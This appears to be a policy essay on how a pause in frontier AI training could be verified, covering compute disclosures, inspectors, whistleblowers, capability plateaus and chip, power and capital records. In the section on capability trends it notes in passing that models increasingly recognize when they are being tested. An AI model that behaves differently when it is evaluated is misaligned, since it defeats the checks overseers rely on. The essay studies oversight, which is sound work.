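Checks on chips may show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether the job is a safety test or a step toward a better model. The developer's records and employees can often reveal the job's purpose, and they may also reveal experiments too small for any sensor to detect. But the developer controls the records and pays the staff, so the value of this evidence depends on how hard it is to fake.

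### What a compute disclosure contains

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which AI companies regularly report how they use their chips and an outside auditor checks the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching the chips off would need these disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the limit using chips that nobody was checking.

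Dean and Larsen describe a method in which the company logs every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The rest of each entry depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Whom the log identifies | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
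| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the result |
| Inference for the company's own use | The user's account | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The employee who owns the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work it was monitoring |

Some customers' contracts forbid the company from storing their conversations, so the log would have no transcripts for them. The company could try to hide its own research by posing as one of these customers.

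The company next converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers and people. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, data preparation, training, and any inference that supports these. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning would therefore usually count, although they look like ordinary inference on the chip. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely.

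The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After it agrees to slow down, the share for capabilities research falls to 19% and the share for customers rises to 51%. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor this allocation.

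For a training pause, the log would be more useful than the published shares, because a ban applies to the size of each run. An auditor would need to follow the links between jobs and add up all the computing that went into one model. The rule has to specify what to include in that sum, such as whether to count the computing a company uses when an old model writes training data for a new one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists the choice of which activities to count among the main difficulties, and warns against standards that discourage companies from managing risks responsibly. Counting safety tests toward the limit, for example, could discourage companies from running them.

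### How auditors would check it

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's claims and that there is no other computing.

For the first task, Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those that the company says don't advance capabilities, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. Suppose a company has 1.2 million H100s, about what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and uses 4% of its computing power for such projects. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the projects would use about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. If one were really a 10^24 FLOP training run, 30 picks would have a 73% chance of including it. A 10^25 FLOP run would almost certainly be picked. But the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor would also have to read the code and use technical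 checks, such as recomputation, to confirm that the code is what ran.

The second task is easier because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. The cloud companies' invoices could confirm the total, though not how the tenant used the chips. Research that happens elsewhere is harder to catch. Lifland points out that a company could use another developer's models for its own research, or have the models it serves to the public do the work and then bring the results back in.

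Dean and Larsen worry most about outside computing and mislabeled capabilities work, because both can develop gradually without anyone intending to lie. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. Companies would publish these statements where false ones carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks covered by California's SB 53 and later in financial reports.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to game it. They argue that with further safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system rather than a result from an audit, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of their plan.

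If the 6% is a share of the company's total computing, it would be acceptable under the proposed slowdown, which would cap capabilities work at 15%. A company at the cap might really be using 21%, about a third of the share in the proposal's example before the slowdown. The same 6% would matter much more under a ban on large training runs. For a company with 1.2 million H100s, it amounts to 72,000 chips, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 40 days or a 10^27 FLOP run in about 13 months.

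### Inspectors across a whole laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", under which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centers, question employees, and read the company's messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

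The proposal needs little new technology. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and save logs of experiments. Inspectors could have AI agents search this material for signs of a violation, starting with the jobs that use the most computing. A large training run involves many people and leaves messages, plans and code behind, so a company would have to falsify many records consistently to hide one. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch such a run, but searching these records is probably the strongest check available at a company the verifier knows about. To find secret projects elsewhere, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which work poorly for small sites.

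Inspectors, half of whom would work for a rival government, would also learn how the company trains its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak. Researchers change employers, publish papers and post breakthroughs on company chat channels, while foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

That reply is only partly convincing. A spy usually gets fragments and can't ask the engineers to explain them, whereas a resident inspector would have the full code and could question the people who wrote it. If the agreement then collapsed, the rival would know how to train the best models. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of danger makes governments refuse inspections. The danger is greatest for whichever country is ahead.

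Enforcing a training pause may require less access than enforcing the detailed rules Choussat and Khoja want, such as limits on the skills a company may train into its models. To enforce a ban on large runs, inspectors could start with the list of jobs and their sizes, and read the code only when a large job had no good explanation.

### METR's access to Anthropic

A milder version of the idea is already under way. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

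METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that progress on well-specified tasks had probably become about twice as fast. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

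Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing. When METR later had better access, it learned more but could show the public less of its evidence.

During a pause, outsiders would probably have to take evaluators' word on whether a company had stopped training. The evidence would be information about compute and training, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as examples of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive.

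*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check the company effectively, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Another concern is that OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of AI usage in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

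Legislation could fix some of this. California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Amodei wants a law on embedded evaluators too, although he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Evaluators with a legal right to stay would be harder to ignore. A rival government would still have little reason to trust an American nonprofit and would probably insist on sending its own people.

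### Progress through small experiments

A company can stop every large run and still improve its methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. A single server can do that much computation in under four days. Both figures are below the limits at which the Scher draft treaty would require monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

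Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers also need bigger tests. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important techniques depends on the scale of training. A pause on large runs would therefore slow research but not stop it.

Algorithmic improvements could also accumulate during a pause. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that progress could surge once large runs resume, or that other developers could steal the unused methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year pause, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end would match one that needed about 10^25 FLOP at the start. A developer who cheated late in the pause would benefit from this as much as one who waited for it to end.

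Scher therefore also considers how governments could verify a ban on some research. The paper lists 28 possible measures, a few of which prevent violations instead of detecting them. The following are typical.

| Measure | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code at declared developers | Forbidden experiments | Inspectors must know that the review covers everything and that nobody has tricked the reviewing AI |
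| Checking training on monitored clusters for new methods | A secret discovery put to use on a large scale | It can't see training at hidden sites |
| Screening the content of inference | AI models doing forbidden research | Users can disguise the work, and the screening must cover nearly all chips |
| Registering research plans in advance | Mostly accidental violations | A deliberate cheat would avoid registering |
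| Signed statements from several employees | Violations by people unwilling to sign a lie | It wouldn't work against a highly competent adversary |
| Allowing chips to run only approved models | Use of models capable of research | Similar systems for preventing media piracy have a poor record |

Scher thinks automated code review and inference screening are the best options for declared companies. Checking large training jobs for new methods is also valuable because it works even if the research stays hidden. A team that found a better algorithm on a secret server could not use it on a big monitored cluster without revealing it to inspectors.

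Probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI, so governments could in principle keep track of them. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But AI systems are doing more and more of the research, and a hidden data center could run copies of them. Once AI systems can do all of the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts.

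### Whistleblowers and interviews

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering above all other methods for finding secret projects. Nobody seems to have established how often insiders reveal secret programs. Any estimate would be too high, because it would omit programs that nobody ever revealed. The evidence from weapons programs is mixed. A defector exposed most of Iraq's biological weapons program, though only after years, while South Africa's nuclear bomb program stayed officially secret until the president announced it.

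Whistleblowers are a good check on a full-sized AI company, but they are much less likely to expose a project run by the few engineers needed to operate 40 servers. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, one with 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure, while one with ten people has a 10% chance.

Governments can make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. If rewards raised each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 5%, even the ten-person project would have a 40% chance of being exposed.

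Employees of AI companies may be more willing to speak up than most weapons scientists, as the many signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggest. But their employers did not strongly object to that statement, whereas a Chinese or American engineer on a secret military project might go to prison for talking.

Interviews let inspectors question people who would not come forward on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher proposes that inspectors verifying a pause ask high-risk researchers whether they have done any forbidden work since the ban, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government overseeing the interview. That oversight would protect the researcher from abuse by foreign inspectors, but it would also discourage a confession. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a polygraph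 could not settle whether a researcher is telling the truth, but nervous or inconsistent answers could help inspectors decide where to look next.

### Whether a halt in capability gains is evidence

If the best models stop improving, that might suggest everyone has stopped training. Anyone can check this by testing public models, without access to a company's offices or chips.

The absence of new models is good evidence of compliance only if a party that cheated would probably release what it had trained. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a party is cheating. If 80% of cheats would release a noticeably better model within a year, as might be true of companies that need customers, a year without such a release lowers that chance to about 5%. If only 10% would release one, as with a government project, the chance falls only to about 18%.

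A company could also be wrongly suspected of cheating if it releases a model trained before the pause months after the pause begins. A register of model hashes could prevent this. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a hash of each saved version of a model with an auditor before using it internally. If companies filed hashes of all their unreleased models on the first day of a pause, they could later prove which models predated it without ever showing the auditor the weights.

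A company may have trained even a truly new and better model without breaking any rule. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He says better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, although computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

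A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, or even 10^26, would have allowed most of those models, so capabilities could keep rising during a pause even if every company complied. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A verifier who estimated the size of a run from the quality of the model might therefore wrongly accuse a compliant company of breaking the limit.

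Another possible measure is pretraining loss. Developers train a model to predict large amounts of text before improving it with reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts that text. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed shared limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

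Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but he objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. These OpenAI models show how large those gains can be. They are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
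| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but their scores are more than 15 points apart, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest score. Kaplan also objects, as oaoage explains, that companies can shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss might push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

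Loss could still help verify a pause if an auditor measured it the same way each time. A model that scored higher with an unchanged loss would probably be an old model with more reinforcement learning. A clear drop in loss would suggest the company had trained a new model from scratch, and the auditor could ask to see the logs for that run.

Capability trends are too irregular to show much on their own. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. If growth halved after a pause began, the slowdown might reflect the pause or a return to the earlier pace. The uncertainty in individual scores could also hide a modest improvement. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158.

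*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they increase. Scher adds that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and concludes that an unexplained gain in ability can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation. A plateau is even weaker evidence of compliance, because a developer violating the pause can produce one by not releasing its best model.

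### What a company pausing alone could publish

A company that pauses before its rivals has a strong reason to convince them that the pause is real, because it wants them to follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends such a pause against Scott Alexander's criticism. In Irving's version, the company stops all frontier training runs, and perhaps its small capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to join.

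Irving would let the company define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than following a rule written for everyone but also makes it easier to leave convenient gaps. To be believed, the company would have to publish the definition before the pause started, saying which teams would stop, how large a run it would still allow, and what would make it resume. Stopping small experiments as well might simplify the auditor's work, because any capabilities job in the log would then be a violation.

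The company could also publish a compute disclosure before the pause and another every two weeks during it. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. Customers would probably notice the change through higher usage limits or lower prices. A company still training in secret would need that computing power, so it would struggle to offer the same improvement.

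Evaluators inside the company could check the logs and the hashes of unreleased models, and report how much of their evidence the company had redacted. The company could promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against anyone who reported a breach of the pause. Its cloud suppliers could confirm how many chips it rented.

All this would have to happen quickly. If the company planned to resume after six months unless others joined, an annual audit would arrive too late to persuade them. Competitors in the same country would probably be easiest to convince, since engineers often move between the companies and would soon learn whether training had stopped.

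## How verifiable a pause is when chips, power or capital is scarce

Training a large model takes chips, electricity to run them, and money to pay for both. A verifier can look for a violation in chip registers, meter readings or company accounts. How much these records reveal depends partly on which input is scarce, because owners track a scarce input closely and leave little of it unused.

The binding input is the one whose shortage limits how much training a developer can do. With a little more of it, and nothing else, the developer could train more. For a single company:

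chips running = min(chips owned, power ÷ power per chip, budget ÷ cost per chip)

A company with 100,000 H100s and a 100 MW grid connection can run only about 70,000 of them, since each needs about 1.4 kW including cooling. The other 30,000 sit in storage. Because power is the constraint, another thousand chips would also go into storage, but one more megawatt would let the company run about 700 of the chips it already has.

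### Which input is scarce in 2026

In the United States, the evidence suggests that chips are the main shortage. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) argues that the largest cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough advanced processors and memory. It forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and that TSMC will not be able to fully meet demand for two years.

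Memory seems to be the component in shortest supply. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI dates the memory bottleneck to 2025 and expects it to continue through 2027. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double next year, but that the company expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion.

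Some companies can get chips more easily than they can put them to use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has contracts for 4.6 GW of power but only about 1.7 GW in operation (Sean, 2026, *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*). According to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), Broadcom could ship far more chips, but its chief executive doubts that customers would deploy them on time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW American data center and finds that a one-year delay would cost its owner about $550 million, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost.

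The case that capital is the bottleneck is weaker. The Information describes it as the emerging bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But money is getting tighter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% in a year, to about $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's alone fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027.

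When Futurum, an analyst firm, asked organizations what most limited their data center computing, 26% named chip supply, 23% power and cooling, and 15% budgets. This fits the other evidence that the main limit is probably chips for the American industry as a whole, but power at particular companies and sites.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that Chinese companies can build data centers more cheaply and pay less for electricity, but can't get enough good chips to fill them. Many Chinese data centers stand idle, partly because of this shortage and partly because customers have been slow to arrive. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

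Nearly all of these sources were written for investors or industrial planners. In the rest of this section, the consequences for a pause are inferences from their figures, except where a source is named for a point about verification.

### When chips are scarce

If developers complied with a pause during a chip shortage, almost every working chip would be serving customers, running permitted research or sealed by inspectors. Owners could easily rent out spare chips, so inspectors would have reason to ask why an unsealed rack was idle.

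Some chips would be idle only because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running. Rapid growth explains most of the gap. If the world's stock triples every year, chips sold in the latest three months make up about 24% of it, and those from the latest six months about 42%. Installation delays of three to six months would therefore leave 5 to 8 million chips waiting, close to the 4 to 8 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

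A verifier can judge an idle chip by how long it has waited to be installed. CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year. With a record of each chip's delivery date, the verifier could ignore chips that arrived last month and ask about any still idle after six months.

When chips are scarce, a violator would have to take them from other buyers to break the pause. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found that other customers had already reserved everything. A secret buyer of 10,000 chips would have to outbid some of those customers, who would notice that their orders were late and might ask where the chips went.

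A shortage also creates opportunities for violators, because high prices make smuggling more profitable and encourage dealers to hold stock. One of the sellers Martin interviewed said most server makers quoted 12 to 16 weeks for delivery, while Supermicro, which had bought some models ahead of demand, could ship in about two weeks. Chips can sit idle in a dealer's warehouse without arousing suspicion, so a register that began with the final customer would miss them.

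A closed inventory is a register that follows every chip from the factory to its certified destruction. It limits hidden training to what can be done with the chips missing from the register, however much power or money someone has. Scarcity by itself does not make the chip count more accurate.

Concentrated ownership would make it easier to account for all AI chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so auditing these five companies would cover about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. The other 6 million, which include most of those in China, are spread among many owners, and most of the computing power left unaccounted for would probably be in this group.

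China is short of chips but has spare buildings and electricity. Idle data centers are so common there that finding one is little evidence of a violation, yet a violator could use one as a finished building with a working grid connection. A supposedly empty data center that drew 20 MW would be hard to explain, so a verifier in China should start with the list of idle data centers and meter their electricity use.

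### When power is scarce

If power is the scarce resource, a country that is observing the pause may still have warehouses full of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies with fixed delivery schedules could end up storing chips they have no electricity to run. Inspectors who found stored H100s would therefore learn little about whether the country was complying.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much less verifiers would learn from finding stored chips than they would in a chip shortage. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that an owner is cheating, and that every cheat keeps some chips in storage. If only 10% of honest owners also stored chips, finding some would raise the verifier's estimate to 71%. If 90% of honest owners stored them, the estimate would rise only to 22%. The verifier still has to count the stored chips, since they could be used to supply a hidden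 site.

Electricity meters become more useful in a power shortage, because a verifier can use them to estimate the most computing a known site could do. CoreWeave's current 1.7 GW could run about 1.2 million H100s, and the 2.9 GW still to come can't add to that until it is available. If every chip were a GB200, which is newer and more efficient, the limit would be closer to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is more than 50% higher for the same power, so the verifier needs a list of the hardware as well as the meter reading.

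Much of the world's AI computing is already at sites where somebody could install such meters. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public map of data centers covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total, up from 15% in November 2025. Several hundred chips could still go undetected within a site meter's margin of error, and inspectors could not tell training from inference by total power alone.

A violator would need electricity that nobody was measuring. A new grid connection would be hard to get quietly while honest companies were waiting years for theirs. Taking over an existing connection, for example by filling a cryptocurrency mine with AI chips, would be easier because the power company would see the same steady demand as before.

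On-site generation is the larger gap in monitoring through grid meters. A power shortage makes those meters informative, but it would also lead more data centers to generate their own power, which the meters don't record. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to open a data center a year sooner. They recommend that governments support off-grid solar and wind power for data centers waiting for a grid connection.

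A verifier could then track the site's fuel supply. Running a 15 MW site on diesel generators would take around 100,000 liters a day, or about three tanker truckloads. Running it on gas would require a pipeline connection, which the gas company would meter. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but supplying a constant 15 MW would require a field of them large enough to find easily by satellite.

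National electricity statistics are much too coarse to reveal a hidden data center. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to judge whether officials exaggerated the growth. That comparison can expose an error of a few percent in a national total, but a hidden data center would be thousands of times smaller.

The price of electricity would not deter anyone either. At 9 cents per kWh, the rate ChinaTalk gives for the US, electricity for a 15 MW site would cost about $12 million a year, a few percent of the cost of the site's chips and building.

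### When capital is scarce

Spending is the easiest of the three inputs to track in total. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta report their capital spending every quarter, and it totaled more than $210 billion between July and September. If money were the main limit on training, a compliant pause might show up quickly in these figures, because companies would stop borrowing for clusters they could no longer use as planned.

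But the figures arrive late. The four companies published their July-to-September results at the end of October, so a payment made on July 1 first appeared almost four months later, and only as part of a total. In that time, 10,000 H100s could finish four consecutive training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

The spending totals also change for reasons unrelated to training. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. A verifier might have mistaken this cut for a slowdown in training. The four companies' combined forecast is $720 billion to $740 billion, and the $20 billion difference would pay for about 50 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

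Converting dollars into chips adds another source of error. Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending last quarter, or up to $33 billion, into servers and networking. That would buy about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100 in a server, or about 2.3 million at ChinaTalk's price for a rack of GB200s. Google also designs many of its own chips, for which it pays a different price.

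Some of the spending never appears in the accounts of the company that uses the chips. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, does not know whether Meta's share will appear in its reported capital spending. CoreWeave's customers are paying it about $9 billion in advance to help fund construction, so one purchase of chips can appear in two companies' accounts.

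Renting chips instead of buying them makes a training run cheaper and harder to recognize in a company's accounts. Anthropic agreed this year to pay up to $15 billion annually for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Even at that price, which may include a large premium, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost at most about $125 million. The tenant can record the rent as an ordinary operating expense, with no capital spending.

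Even perfect records of chip purchases would not show how the chips were being used. Google's purchases are fairly well known, but Epoch AI estimates that its research division, Google DeepMind, could have been using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The difference of 1.5 million is enough to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in under three weeks.

#### Canceled orders

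A company that wanted to prove it had paused could cancel its orders for new chips. A cancellation is better evidence than a press release because it costs money and the seller can confirm it from its own records. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. If auditors recorded such commitments on the first day of a pause, they could ask about every later change.

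Continued spending is weak evidence that a company is violating a pause. Its spending commitments can cover electricity, buildings and chips for serving customers, so it might cancel very little even if it complied. Contracts may also require it to keep paying for years.

What happens to the canceled chips depends on which input is scarce. With more than $100 billion of unmet demand for chips, Nvidia could sell them to another buyer within days. Total sales would stay the same, and the verifier might know much less about the new buyer. If capital were scarce, there might be no other buyer, and production would fall. In both cases the company would keep the chips already in its data centers, and a company with a million of them could break the pause without new ones.

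#### Financial intelligence

Governments can look at individual payments as well as published totals. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to chipmakers, and compare both with customs records. American banks already report suspicious transactions to a government agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

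A violator could get around this with a network of shell companies, as the same paper notes. It could split $400 million into 100 payments of $4 million. If companies spent $700 billion a year on data centers in payments of that size, they would make 175,000 payments, and a screening system that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 1,750 false leads a year. Payments within a government, such as from a defense ministry to a state-owned chipmaker, might never pass through a bank that would report them.

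Financial intelligence works better when investigators already have a lead from another source. If an inventory shows that 10,000 chips went missing after a sale in Singapore, bank records can reveal who paid for them and what else the buyer acquired, such as cooling equipment or a lease. Inspectors can then use those payments to find a site to visit.

### A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents

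A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is near the smallest that satellites can be expected to find and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten months. Its chips, power and capital all look tiny compared with the relevant totals.

| Input | Needed for the site | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 20.2 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 0.05% |
| Power | 10 to 15 MW | About 480 GW, the average US load | 0.002% to 0.003% |
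| Capital | About $400 million | $670 billion spent by large US technology companies in 2026 | 0.06% |

The lower power figure uses Koopmanschap and Barten's round number of 1 kW per H100. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, which works out to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. The average load is based on US electricity use of about 4.2 trillion kWh a year.

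The cost is less certain. Ten thousand H100s in servers would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and construction at ChinaTalk's figure of $10 million per megawatt would add about $140 million, bringing the total to $450 million. A site filled with GB200s would cost only about $235 million for 56 racks and a 9 MW building, because one rack costs about $2.6 million and matches about 180 H100s. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 15 MW site would cost $750 million. The share of spending could therefore range from 0.035% to 0.11%, with 0.06% a reasonable middle figure.

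Phillips-Robins and colleagues published the $670 billion figure in June. $400 million is about 0.055% of the latest forecast for just four companies. If the world's stock of chips has grown to about 50 million H100-equivalents, the site's share has fallen to 0.02%.

A verifier could not find the site by subtracting known uses from any of these totals, because the errors are far too large. The uncertainty about Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone is 67 times the size of the site, American electricity demand constantly fluctuates by much more than 15 MW, and the spending forecast spans $20 billion. The verifier has to follow particular chips, power lines or payments instead, and these differ much more than the percentages suggest.

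- A chip has a serial number, so with a good register the trail survives for as long as the chip does.
- Electricity has no serial number, but it has to keep arriving at one place for months. Although 15 MW is nothing to the national grid, it is as much as about 12,000 American homes use, and would be a large load for a local substation. The person most likely to notice works for the local power company.
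- A dollar is interchangeable with any other and can come from anywhere. Once the violator has paid for the chips and the building, the site needs little more money. Investigators who miss the payments might not get a second chance.

Chips are the easiest of the three to trace and money the hardest, though their shares are nearly equal. Power falls in between, with a share about one-twentieth the size. This ordering assumes that someone keeps a register of chips. For chips sold before a register existed, bank records might be the best remaining way to trace them.

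A similar site in China would stand out more. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system is nearly twice as fast as a rack of GB200s, costs about $8 million and draws about 600 kW. About 33 of them would provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would draw 22 MW including cooling, more than twice as much as the GB200s, and need a larger cooling plant. At Chinese construction prices, the whole site would cost about $400 million.

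### How a pause changes what is scarce

A pause could end the shortage assumed so far. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a company takes 45% of its computing away from capabilities research. If the company had 1.2 million H100s, this would free 540,000 of them, along with about 750 MW of power and whatever it had planned to spend on more chips. The freed chips could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in under eight weeks.

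In the first months of a pause, companies could probably use most of the chips freed from training to serve customers, by relaxing usage limits. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic had too few servers to meet demand, leaving paying users with usage limits and outages. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

Whether chips would stay scarce during a pause depends on chip production. Suppose that training takes 40% of the world's AI computing, serving customers takes 60%, and the stock of chips triples every year. Customer demand would then have to grow fivefold in the first year of a pause to keep every chip in use. If factories stopped making chips when the pause began, demand would have to grow by only two-thirds.

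Algorithmic progress would continue during a pause, so better software could also leave chips idle. Meta expects to make its Muse AI service more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The service would then need fewer chips, unless people used it ten times as much or Meta gave them larger models. Lower prices tend to bring in more customers, but nobody knows how many.

A pause would also remove part of today's demand for chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of this year's tight chip supply and of a rise of about 30% in hourly chip rental prices. Some of the chips they rent are for training. A verifier who relied on the shortage before a pause would therefore overestimate how scarce chips would be during it.

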